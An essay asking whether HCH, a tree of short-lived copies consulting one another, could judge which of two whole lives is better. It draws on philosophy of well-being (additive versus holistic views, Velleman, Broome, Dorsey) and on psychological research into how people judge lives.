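# Can HCH Judge a Whole Life? Dividing the Evaluation of Lives Among Short-Lived Copies

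## What is HCH, and how would it judge a whole life?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person has a limited time to answer a question, but he can ask copies of himself smaller questions. Each copy can ask further copies still smaller ones, and the person uses the answers he gets back to give his own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that first appeared in 2016. He offered it as a precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment" and hoped that someone might one day build a machine to approximate it.

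Philosophers had wanted something similar for a different purpose. Many hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew enough, and they have argued for decades about how much she would need to know and whether anyone could know that much. Both lines of thought bear on the old question of which of the lives open to a person would be better for her.

### The tree of copies

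Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine to consult. So the Hugh it imitates also has a machine, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on. These copies form a tree. The root copy, at the top, receives the original question and gives the final answer. Below him are the copies he consults, and below them the copies they consult.

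In the comments on the post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends, since if Hugh hands every question to the machine, the copy inside will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails and described one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself and splits up the rest. Suppose someone asks him to prove a mathematical conjecture. The root copy can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he gives each lemma to a separate copy. The copy with the first lemma can't prove it either, but he could with three smaller ones, so he sends these down in turn. A copy who can prove his smaller lemma writes out the proof and passes it up. The copy above him now has a proof of one smaller lemma, and perhaps a disproof of another and a report of no progress on the third. He uses these to settle his own lemma, or sends down new questions.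 The root copy then writes his answer using what his three copies report about their lemmas.

Messages travel only up and down the tree, so copies in distant branches may unknowingly prove the same lemma repeatedly. A variant called strong HCH lets copies write to one another and share a memory. In HCH, questions also have to get smaller on the way down. If a question can lead back to itself, several patterns of answers may fit the definition, including bad ones. The commenter cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano accepted that the definition doesn't exclude bad solutions and that someone would have to rule them out.

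### A day each

As the commenter Rafael Harth pointed out, HCH is a family of procedures, one for each combination of person and thinking time. Time stops for a copy while he waits for his answers, so consulting others takes only the effort of asking and reading.

What could such a tree do? Cousin_it proposed a concrete size: ten levels, ten queries for each copy, and one day of thought apiece. The number of copies is then

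1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111,

and at a day each they do about 3.04 million years of thinking. Yet no copy thinks for more than a day. Any line from the root to the bottom of the tree passes through ten copies, and so through ten days of thought, and everything that the other billion have done reaches the root copy as ten answers.

Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. He added that this depends on the person, that it is hard to know, that most people are less optimistic, and that the copies would probably need "pointers", short labels that let a copy pass on a long document without reading it. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like, but nobody in the thread answered. His worry is reasonable and applies well beyond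 physics. If some kinds of understanding take a person more than a day to acquire, even a billion copies with a day each may never acquire them.

Christiano had raised a related doubt in an earlier essay on Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*. A four-year-old who could consult copies of himself about political economy would reach an answer no better than his first reaction, and an adult with only a few seconds per question might do just as badly. Christiano hoped that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because he knows to ask how he should approach a question and has time to use the reply. No one knows where that threshold lies for judging lives.

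The other limit is on how much a copy sees. He sees only the question that someone above him chose to ask and the answers he gets from the copies below him. In the Arbital essay, questions and answers are computer files of up to a gigabyte. A gigabyte of plain text is about 170 million words, which would take more than a year to read without sleep, so the time limit restricts what a copy can see even where the size of the messages doesn't. Some versions of HCH also restrict the messages severely.

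The general name for this way of working is factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks for workers who each see little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, introduces it with a smaller tree. You have fifteen minutes and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies who are as able and motivated as you are. They also have fifteen minutes, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. Each of them then gets a hundred assistants too. Ought left open which tasks, if any, such a tree could not do.

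These questions are still open. In a recent trial reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), an AI model divided questions into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of, and left the rest to people. The questions concerned fact, reasoning and behaviour, like those that people face when they oversee AI systems. Groups of three raters were right on 64.5% of items with this help and 62.5% without it. However, on the items that the AI got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the help. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of dividing questions, because on the largest set the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks and the raters mostly checked its work. Every item also had a reference answer to score against, which evaluations of lives do not have.

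### Why call the result enlightened?

Someone's enlightened judgment is, roughly, the view he would reach if he thought a matter through properly, but it is hard to say what "properly" means. The Arbital essay starts from the fact that answering any complicated question depends on answering others. The length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which depends on each member's competence, which in turn depends on many psychological facts. Hugh would like the right answers to all of these questions before he answers the original one.

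So let J be a function that returns an answer to any question, and let R_J(Q) be the answer that Hugh himself would give to question Q after a few days' work in which he may call on J as often as he likes. J is Hugh's considered judgment if, for every question Q,

J(Q) = R_J(Q).

When Hugh can consult J, he reaches the same answer J already gives, so more reflection of the same kind changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random. There may be more than one, which is why the brainwashing answers are possible.

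The method works perfectly for some questions, such as whether White can force a win from a given chess position. Hugh considers each of White's moves and asks a copy whether White still wins with Black to play. The copies do the same until they reach checkmates, which the rules of the game decide. If every copy is right about his own position, the root copy is right about the game. Christiano granted that most questions don't divide so neatly, and a life looks like a hard case because no rules settle the smallest questions about it. A chess player can also judge a position knowing almost nothing about how the game reached it, but it is far from clear that anyone can judge a decade of a life knowing so little about what came before it.

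HCH is attractive as an ideal because it specifies who answers, with what help and for how long, and takes all its values from Hugh. Christiano claimed only that it was the best precise specification he knew of, "for now", and said it had plenty of problems.

People who discuss HCH tend to mean one of three things by it, and they can easily misunderstand one another. Some treat it as a philosophical ideal, a more precise version of the vague notion of enlightened judgment. On this reading it fails if it clashes with firm intuitions about that notion, for instance that an enlightened view draws on many angles and doesn't shift without new information. Others treat it as all or half of an alignment scheme, a target for training AI systems to act as a person would want. An engineer might build a program that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same program, and would then worry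 about how closely it matches the real tree and what it costs to run. Theorists of computation treat Hugh as a basic operation, like a single step of a computer, and ask which problems a tree of such operations can solve. The guess about general relativity concerns computing power. Whether Hugh ought to accept the tree's verdict on his own life is a question about the ideal, but computing power matters here too, because a tree that can't evaluate a life is a poor ideal for judging one.

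### The fully informed self

Philosophers construct the idealised self differently. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, starts from the simplest view, that a thing is good for a person if and only if she desires it. That can't be right, since she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. She needs to know those effects and her alternatives, be able to understand what she learns, and reason soundly from ends to means. But a person who knows every fact about two films still doesn't know how they would affect her until she has seen them. On the strongest version of the view, therefore, what is good for her is what she would want if she had experienced every life open to her.

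A full-information account holds that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully knew and could vividly imagine her options. The informed version of her is the ideal advisor. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the actual person A and the advisor A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want, because A+ may have different needs from A, such as having no need for more information. Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

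Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options settle which was better, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls among those who developed or endorsed it. He also defends it against an objection from David Enoch. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, but if a person's good does depend on her desires, Enoch asks why we should clean up the desires. Sobel answers that information lets her desire respond to the option as it would really be. If he is right, somebody in the HCH tree has to grasp what the life in question would be like.

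Both proposals are forms of what the essay *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure. The ideal advisor's procedure is to learn everything, while HCH's is to consult copies of Hugh, each of whom remains about as ignorant as Hugh is now.

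### Hugh's two lives

Suppose that Hugh is thirty and asks the tree which of two lives would be better for him. In one he goes abroad, fails for years and succeeds late. In the other he stays at home, is happy early and then declines. Predicting how a life will go is a separate task from judging it, and the copies can't discover a fact by consulting one another if nobody has the evidence for it. Christiano's example of such a fact is the exact weight of Mars. So we will assume that the tree has a complete written record of both lives, several million words each, and that the copies can refer one another to particular chapters.

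The root copy has ten queries. He spends three on comparing the two lives for work, friendship and health, and five on comparing them decade by decade, from Hugh's thirties to his seventies, and keeps two in reserve. The copy assigned friendship can't read everything that bears on it either, so he asks about particular friends and particular years. Near the bottom of the tree, a copy spends his day reading a bundle of letters and reports whether the two people who wrote them were close. The copies then pass their answers back up the tree. The life abroad is judged better for work, the life at home slightly better for friendship, and the two about even for health. The copy who compared the thirties thinks the life at home is plainly better, and the copy who compared the sixties thinks the opposite.

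The root copy now has eight reports and most of his day left. He could add them up, but the years of failure abroad appear under both work and the thirties, so he would count them against Hugh twice. He also hasn't been told whether the failure made the success possible, or what the early happiness at home came to mean to the man who lost it. He can use a reserve query on each of these questions and get two more reports. Neither he nor anyone below him can read the two lives in full.

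Hugh wanted a whole-life judgment, a verdict on how good each life is as a whole for the man who lives it, as distinct from how good its moments or aspects are. He would face the same difficulty if he asked about a policy, such as always putting work before friends, because he would have to judge it by the pattern it produced over many occasions. When the evaluation is divided among copies, the root copy may be able to reach, from their reports, the conclusion Hugh would reach if he could take in both lives in full, or the verdict may depend on a view of the whole that no copy has.

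An ideal advisor must know both lives from the inside. The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that any one person could, as Norlin (1995) recounts in a review of her work. No one in HCH has to know that much. Does that free Hugh's tree from her objection, or does it leave no one in the tree able to say which life is better?

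## Can the value of a life be worked out from the value of its parts?

Hugh's root copy could finish his job with simple arithmetic if the value of a life were the sum of the value of its moments. Each copy would score the stretch of life he had read, the copy above him would add up the scores, and the life with the larger total would be the better one. This is the additive view. If w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ measure how well off a man is in each period of his life, the value of his life is

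V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Philosophers usually call this view atomism and its rivals holism. Kraut defends a version of atomism in the chapter *Well-Being and Time*. He argues that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that the story a life makes should count only where it affects experience. Health economists use similar arithmetic when they total a patient's quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by the patient's health. Herlitz objects to using such lifetime totals to decide who is worse off, because that requires assuming that a life's value is strictly additive.

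John Broome worked out a careful version of the view in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). A sum needs a zero point, and he sets it at the level where going on living would be neither better nor worse for a person. In a review also titled *Weighing Lives*, Cullity (2005) notes that Broome offers the sum only as a "default theory" and points out several places where it might need revision.

### What adding up requires

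Adding the values of a life's parts makes sense only if the parts are separable, meaning that someone can rank one part without knowing what the others contain. In *The value of living longer*, Broome splits this condition in two. It must make sense to value each time on its own, and the valuations of all the times must together include everything that affects the value of the whole. He was writing about the health of populations, but the condition also applies to a single life.

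The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes a weak form of separability from a strong one. If a man prefers more pay to less, and more free time to less, whatever else his life contains, his preferences are weakly separable. They are not strongly separable if his willingness to give up some pay for some free time depends on whether he has children. Strong separability requires that his ranking of any combination of parts stay the same whatever the other parts are. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if a person's ranking is complete and consistent, and at least three things matter to him, the ranking can be represented by a sum if and only if it is strongly separable (infinite cases also require a technical condition). Each part can have its own scale, so a good year at seventy need not count as much as a good year at thirty.

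The parts must also be distinct. The textbook's example is someone choosing between a small central flat and a larger one in the suburbs. On location, size and cost, the central flat scores −2 and the suburban one 0. If he then scores the short commute and the later mornings separately, the totals become 0 and −2, and the central flat wins only because he has counted its location three times. Hugh's root copy risked counting the years of failure abroad more than once in the same way.

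Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, avoids double counting by adding only what he calls basics, which are things that are good or bad for someone in themselves and whose value doesn't come from their components, such as an episode of pleasure. If Connie's happiness is worth 10 and Tatjana's is worth 10, the two together are worth 20, and adding that 20 to the two tens to get 40 would be a mistake. Hugh's tree could do the same by listing the basics in each life and counting each one once, no matter which copies had come across it.

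### Uphill and downhill

The best-known attack on the additive view is Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He describes one life that begins in deprivation and improves to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and declines into misery. We can match each good or bad moment in one life with an equal moment in the other. He thinks most people would still call the improving life better. He claims only that this judgment is reasonable to consider, whereas the additive view rules it out in advance.

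He adds that nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography thinks the subject's early years limit how well or badly the life could turn out. Yet if well-being simply accumulated, a happy childhood would guarantee the life a certain minimum value, whatever disasters followed.

Philosophers disagree about why an uphill life might be better. Michael Slote compared a politician who gains power after years without it, and dies in office, with one who wins the same office young, loses it and never regains it. He thought the first more fortunate, and suggested that we care more about goods that come late. *All's Well That Ends Well?*, by Fletcher, describes Slote as also giving well-being in the prime of life more weight than well-being in childhood or old age. Velleman doubts that timing is what matters. He, in his example, considers a politician who is offered ten years of success, either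 in his thirties or in his fifties. The politician would probably be indifferent if he knew nothing else about his life, but would start to care if he heard that the late success would follow a slow climb and the early one would precede a collapse.

Velleman's own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In one of his examples, a man has ten bad years of marriage, divorces, and immediately remarries happily. In another, the ten bad years lead to happiness with the same wife, and he comes to see them as its foundation. The levels of well-being can be the same at every moment, but in the second life the bad years were not wasted. Velleman prefers the second life, and not only because the man wanted his first marriage to work and got his wish. He also considers a version in which the man wished just as strongly to start afresh with someone else. In each life one wish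 then comes true and the other does not, and Velleman still prefers the life in which the man's efforts succeeded.

G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities, meaning that the value of the whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Michael Stocker, whom Velleman cites, counts the value of a life as an example. Velleman also gives the example of egg rolls. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce apart. The same goes for the aspects of a life. We judge a man's finances without asking about his health, but what a million dollars does for him may depend on whether he is well enough to use it. So the root copy can't safely add up the reports on his work, friendships and health either.

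Antti Kauppinen goes further than Velleman and treats the right narrative relations between events as valuable in themselves. According to *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015), Kauppinen also thinks that we assign value to particular moments when we have the whole life in view. Nobody in Hugh's tree ever has the whole life in view.

### Can a sum account for the shape?

A defender of addition can say that these examples include extra well-being or pain that we haven't counted. In *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Feldman argues that a carefully developed hedonism survives objections about the shape of a life. For instance, decline usually makes people unhappy, and a hedonist can count that unhappiness as it occurs. Dorsey replies with the case of O. J. Simpson, the American football star who was tried for murder and later imprisoned for another crime. Even if Simpson minds being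 in prison but not that he was once better off, Dorsey thinks his life lacks something found in its mirror image, the life of a young offender who becomes a celebrated coach. Dorsey is appealing to intuition, and how far to trust such intuitions is partly a question for psychologists.

Hersch and Weltman, in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, explain the intuition differently. They use Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. Their Button gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age, for a total of 52 whether he lives these stages forwards or backwards. At any moment, though, the forwards Button has better things ahead of him and worse things behind him, which anyone in the middle of a life would want. That is different from wanting an upward slope, because the backwards Button would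 also get what he hoped for if his well-being began to rise halfway through, though his life would then form a V. This explains well how lives look from the inside, but it doesn't explain Velleman's two marriages, where the curves are identical and only the relation between the years differs.

Dorsey agrees that slopes don't matter in themselves. He compares a weekend that starts with a party and ends with a hangover with one that starts with a hangover and ends with a party, and thinks neither is better. He also doesn't think that the baseball manager Jack McKeon, who won the World Series in his seventies, had a better life than the footballer John Riggins, who peaked at thirty-three, just because McKeon's success came later. An upward slope is usually a sign that the events of a life belong to a long project that succeeded.

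Dorsey then argues that this is compatible with the additive view. He rejects Velleman's assumption that how well off a man is at a moment depends only on that moment. He thinks someone who wandered into a theatre and happened to win the Heisman Trophy, college football's highest award, would gain less from it, even at the moment of winning, than a player who had worked for it for years. Simpson's Heisman was also worth less to him because of the disgrace that followed. If moments take their value partly from their relations to other moments, the value of a life can still be the sum of the values of its moments. Dorsey grants that this ranks lives exactly as Velleman's view would.

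Cullity raises a difficulty for moves of this kind. Nelson Mandela's years in prison on Robben Island were bad for him, yet his life was better because he triumphed over them. Broome might say that when someone completes a project, the effort turns out to have been good for him while it lasted. Cullity finds it hard to believe that prison made Mandela better off at the time. Dorsey could give a milder answer, since on his view a bad year can become less bad without becoming good. But Cullity also suspects that we are judging the life first and then dividing its value among the years. Broome similarly warns that "dispersing" a value, or dividing the known value of a whole among its parts so that they add up, doesn't help someone who needs the values of the parts to find the value of the whole.

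On Dorsey's account, a copy of Hugh who reads about the year of the trophy can't score it without knowing what happened twenty years later. Bradley also keeps the sum, by allowing that some basics may last a long time, but a basic that lasts thirty years is too long for one copy to judge in a day. Both theories are additive, but neither gives the copies parts that they can judge alone, and for Hugh this matters more than who is right about addition.

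### Lives A and B

The reverse is also possible, and a tree can compute some values exactly even though they aren't sums of well-being. Take two lives of four periods each. Life A has levels 2, 4, 6 and 8, and life B has 8, 6, 4 and 2, so both sum to 20. Fletcher reports that Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think improvement is good in itself. Suppose that they are right, that decline is bad in itself, and that each change from one period to the next counts for half its size. When we add up all the changes in a life, every level except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so drops out. What remains is

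V = sum + ½ (last − first).

Life A scores 20 + 3 = 23, and life B scores 20 − 3 = 17.

Suppose one copy gets the early half of life A and another gets the late half. The first reports a sum of 6, a first level of 2 and a last level of 4. The second reports 14, 6 and 8. The copy above them adds the two sums, then takes the first level from the early half and the last level from the late half. This gives him 20, 2 and 8, from which he calculates a value of 23. If there is someone above him, he passes up those three numbers instead. The message is three numbers long however many copies there are, so the method works for eighty years as well as for four periods.

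This would not work if the copies reported only their verdicts. By the same rule, the early half of A is worth 7 and the late half 15, for a total of 22. The halves of B are worth 13 and 5, for a total of 18. Both totals are wrong by one because neither copy sees the step between the halves, from 4 to 6 in A and from 6 to 4 in B. So each copy also has to report the levels at the edges of his stretch, even though they add nothing to his verdict on it.

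The example is a little easier than it looks, because for lives of equal length the rule is still a weighted sum and therefore separable. It adds half the first level, all the middle levels, and one and a half times the last. Separability fails when lives can grow longer. A life with levels 1 and 5 scores 8 and beats a life with levels 6 and 3, which scores 7½. If both lives gain a third period at level 4, the order reverses, with the first scoring 11½ and the second 12.

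Other rules break separability even for lives of the same length. Suppose a life is worth its sum minus its largest single drop. Then 5, 6, 4 is worth 13 and 8, 4, 4 is worth 12, so the first life is better. If both lives end at 0 instead of 4, they are worth 5 and 8, and the second is better. The two openings therefore can't be ranked without knowing the ending. The tree can still get the right answer if each copy adds a fourth number to his report, the largest drop within his own stretch, and the copy above takes the largest of these drops and any that occur where the stretches meet.

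Decomposition could still work even though the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its parts. This requires the tree to have a short report on each part that contains everything the rest of the life might make relevant. Whether such reports can be written depends on what the value of a life is like, and there are three possibilities.

- **The value is additive**, with parts that the copies can score alone. One number from each copy is enough.
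- **The value is holistic but follows a rule that someone can state.** The copies need to know the rule and report whatever it calls for. Slote's weights for different ages are of this kind, and so is Fletcher's own proposal, that well-being at the very end of a life counts for more than at any other point.
- **The value shows only in a person's response to the whole life.** No one can tell the copies in advance what to report, and this may be a limit on HCH itself.

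Velleman is hard to classify. His claim that no algorithm could compute a life's value from amounts of momentary well-being, even if it took account of their order, sounds like the last possibility. But it rules out only calculations from bare amounts, and copies can send words as well as numbers. He compares the problem to justice. If a just distribution depends only on the proportions of the shares, anyone can compute it from the amounts, but if it depends on desert, they must also know what people did, which copies can report. The obstacle is that Velleman gives no rule for telling which life stories are good. Dorsey complains that he says only that a good life story is the story of a good life. Dorsey himself says that the relations that matter are those that tie events into long-term projects, which is at least the beginning of a rule.

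### When one year bears on another

Suppose the rule includes redemption. A success redeems a failure only if it grew out of that failure, so an election victory redeems a politician's years of toil, but a lottery win does not. Someone has to consider the failure and the success together, but the two may be decades apart and assigned to different copies.

A life of 80 years contains 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs of years. The root copy has only ten queries, but he can divide the pairs among ten copies, and each of them can divide his share among ten more. The fifth level of the tree has 10,000 copies, more than enough to give each pair its own copy. If the record of the life is four million words long, two years of it take up about 100,000 words, which a copy can read in a day. Pairs of days would be harder because there are about 427 million of them, but the bottom level of the tree has a billion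 copies.

A bigger difficulty than the number of pairs is that some connections involve more than two years. Whether a success at fifty-five grew out of a failure at thirty-two may depend on a conversation at forty-one that neither year's record mentions. The tree could check all 82,160 groups of three years, but there are 2⁸⁰ possible groups of all sizes, or about a million billion billion. No tree of this size could check them all, so someone would have to guess which connections were worth following.

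Copies could also avoid the pairs by passing a list of unresolved matters up to the copies above, such as a failure that nothing has yet redeemed, and those copies could look for what became of each one. This is the method used for lives A and B, with words in place of numbers. But a list of everything that might matter later can grow with every year of the life, whereas that method never needs more than three numbers.

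### Policies

If Hugh asks about a policy, such as always putting work before friends, the root copy can at least read the whole policy, which fits in a line, but he can't read the whole of the lives it would lead to. The value of those lives could again be additive, follow some other rule, or be apparent only in a response to the whole life.

If the value of a life is additive, the copies can judge each occasion separately, weighing an evening's work against a missed dinner, for example, and then add up the results. Velleman would object that a person can balance present and future goods with great care and still be imprudent, if he never considers what sort of life they make. Character traits are especially hard to judge this way. A loyal friend and a fair-weather friend both visit when visiting is easy, so a copy that sees only one such visit can't tell them apart.

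Broome finds the same difficulty with long life. He imagines two countries in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. Snapshots of the two countries are identical, yet the country with longer lives seems better off. One possible fix is to count each person's life expectancy as part of his well-being at every moment. Broome tests this on another pair of countries. In one, everybody lives for two years. In the other, a quarter of the people live for three years and the rest for one. At any moment the two people alive in either country have a combined life expectancy of four years, so the method ranks the countries equally, although the average life is longer in the first. The method fails because long-lived people appear in more of the snapshots. Crediting each visit with a share of loyalty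 would fail in much the same way, since a man whose friends live next door would be credited with more loyalty just because he had more chances to visit.

Loyalty may still follow a rule. Say a man is loyal if he stands by his friends whenever doing so requires a sacrifice. Each copy takes a batch of occasions and reports how many required a sacrifice and on how many of those he stood by his friends. Suppose there were 40 such occasions in his life, and he stood by his friends on 39 but dropped one friend the week the police charged that friend with fraud. An additive score would be close to perfect, but under the rule he was not loyal. The tree can easily reach that verdict by adding up the copies' counts and comparing the totals, 40 and 39.

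But the friend may have asked him to lie in court. Then perhaps he was right to leave, and the thirty-nine times he stayed may look more like an inability to refuse than loyalty. A more elaborate rule, with another number or two in each report, might cover this. However, if people can recognise loyalty only by considering the whole friendship, no set of counts will be enough.

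## How reliable are people's judgments of whole lives when nothing is divided?

Psychologists have been collecting people's reactions to descriptions of whole lives for decades, and some of those reactions are odd. This is a reason to doubt that Hugh's tree should be graded by how close it comes to the verdict he would give after taking in both lives at once. The examples of the two marriages and the loyal friend make that verdict seem like the right answer, because they describe a life and rely on how it strikes us.

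### Endings and lengths

The research began with short episodes. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial the students held the other hand in the water for the same minute and then for thirty seconds more, while the experimenters warmed it by one degree, making it less unpleasant but still unpleasant. When the students could choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

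Kahneman explained such choices by the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last, and almost ignore how long it lasted, which he called duration neglect. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of .58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later rating of it. The effect of duration was close to zero. However, the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

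Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, applied the idea to whole lives. In three studies, participants read about invented lives and rated them. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also preferred a terrible life with some moderately bad years added to the same life without them. Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of a chapter by Kahneman, describes the case of Jen, one of the invented people. Doubling her very happy life from 30 years to 60 did not change its rated desirability, and adding five slightly happy years lowered the raters' estimates of her total happiness.

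Kahneman thinks people average when they should add. Suppose Jen has 30 years at 9 out of 10. Five more years at 6 raise her total from 270 to 300 but lower her average to about 8.6. Doubling the 30 years at 9 doubles her total but leaves her average at 9. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found that moderate years had less effect in the middle of a life than at the end, and the average is the same in both cases.

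### Mood and question order

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, suggested that mood affects how people judge even their own lives, which they know far better than Jen's. They had 61 students describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, and interviewed another 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole. The effect of the rain disappeared when the interviewer first mentioned the weather, apparently because people then blamed the rain for their low mood.

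In nine later replications, with 2,046 participants in all, researchers mostly found no significant effect of mood, and the effects they did find were much smaller than the original ones. If the larger original effects were typical, Hugh might have no settled verdict for a tree to match.

The effect of question order also turned out to be smaller than first reported. In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the life question came first, but correlated at .66 when the dating question came first. Schimmack and Oishi later pooled many studies of this kind and found that order usually makes only a small difference. People seem to answer mostly from things that are on their minds regardless of question order.

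Even so, one person's judgment of the same life can change. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009), 68 students rated 18 short life stories on scales from 0 to 100. The first and last stories described the same ordinary man, who works hard, raises two children, goes fly-fishing and dies at 75. The average rating of his life's goodness differed by only 2.9 points between the two readings, but the correlation between students' first and second ratings was .70 for goodness and .59 for total happiness. The average judgment of many Hughs would be very steady, but a single Hugh comparing two lives of similar quality could well give a different answer the second time.

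### A mistake or a preference?

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi point out that participants' ratings don't match a simple sum of pleasure and pain over the years. This mismatch makes the ratings mistaken only if the value of a life is such a sum, which Velleman and others deny. So the James Dean effect may show that people judge lives badly or that they care how a life ends.

The cold-water experiment supports the first view. Thirty extra seconds of discomfort don't plausibly give a laboratory session a shape that makes up for the added pain, so the students seem to have chosen more pain for nothing. Kahneman also imagines a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch on the disk makes a horrible noise near the end. The listener may say that the noise ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only his memory of the half hour of pleasure he had already had. The judgments about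 Jen look no better. Adding happy years can't reduce a person's total happiness, whatever the shape of her life, and thirty more very happy years should count for something on almost any theory.

Rozin and Stellar's main result is even harder to defend. In one of their stories, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and the world praises him until he dies. In a second version, people learn after his death that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. The average rating of how good his life was fell from 86.0 to 57.9 in the second version. That is reasonable enough, since Alex had devoted his life to curing diseases and had failed. But the rating of how much happiness his life contained also fell, from 84.8 to 71.7, although he never heard the news. Rozin and Stellar suggest a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one thing spreads to others, though they allow that some students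 may not have taken "happiness" to mean the sum of what Alex felt. If a halo effect lowered the happiness rating, it may also account for an unknown part of the 28-point drop in the rating of how good his life was.

The best evidence for the other view also comes from Kahneman. He didn't believe reasonable people would stand by the judgment about Jen's extra years after comparing the two lives directly, so he urged the researchers to have each participant rate both versions in immediate succession. He later wrote that he had been wrong, because participants still overwhelmingly thought the disappointing years made the life worse. People usually correct an oversight when they see the two cases together, so a judgment they keep after the comparison may reflect something they value.

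People can also disregard endings when a question calls for it. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used data from 1,889 people who recorded how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks. Afterwards the participants rated how happy they were in general, and some also estimated their average answer over the four weeks. For the general question, each person's actual average explained 45.7% of the variation in ratings, and adding the happiest and last moments raised this to 48.1%. For the question about the average, the same addition raised it only from 54.9% to 55.1%. The participants' best days and weeks still had some extra influence on their estimates. But if people can largely ignore a final moment when asked for an average, they may be giving endings weight deliberately when asked how good a life was.

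A separate group of 38 people rated how interesting a book or film each life in Rozin and Stellar's study would make. Across the stories, these ratings had almost no correlation (.06) with how good the lives were rated, so the students who judged the lives were not simply rewarding good stories.

On this evidence, people who judge a life as a whole are poor at judging how much happiness it contains and how much its length matters, but better at judging whether its ending matters. If Hugh reads about two very happy lives, one of sixty years and one of thirty, and rates them equal while his tree rates the longer one higher, the tree is probably right. But Hugh has good reason to object if the tree ignores how a life ended.

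Dividing the work doesn't remove these habits, because each copy still judges whatever he reads as a whole. When the root copy divides a life into decades, the end of each decade becomes a new ending, so a bad year may count for more at thirty-nine than at forty-one. He could check for this by using a reserve query to have the life judged again with divisions at thirty-five, forty-five and so on, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

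### Scores first, impression later

The root copy has to combine the reports, either by a formula or by forming an overall impression. Psychologists have compared the two methods for decades, mostly in medicine, education and hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, collected 17 studies in which a formula and human judges predicted applicants' job or academic performance from the same information. The formulas' predictions correlated over 50% more strongly with later job performance than the judges' did, even though many of the judges knew the jobs and organisations well. The advantage is smaller in studies of health and behaviour, where Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in between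 a third and a half of the studies.

The judges' main problem is inconsistency. An interviewer gives a lot of weight to one applicant's past achievements and less to the next applicant's, usually without a good reason. Researchers can work out the average weights behind an interviewer's past decisions and apply them to every applicant. Kuncel and colleagues report that this model predicts better than the interviewer does. They add that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. This is encouraging for a tree, because most of its copies only collect information.

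Suppose that Hugh's past comparisons of lives imply weights of 0.5 for work, 0.3 for friendship and 0.2 for health. If the copies score the life abroad 8, 5 and 6, and the life at home 5, 6 and 6, the totals are

abroad: 4.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 6.7
home: 2.5 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 5.5.

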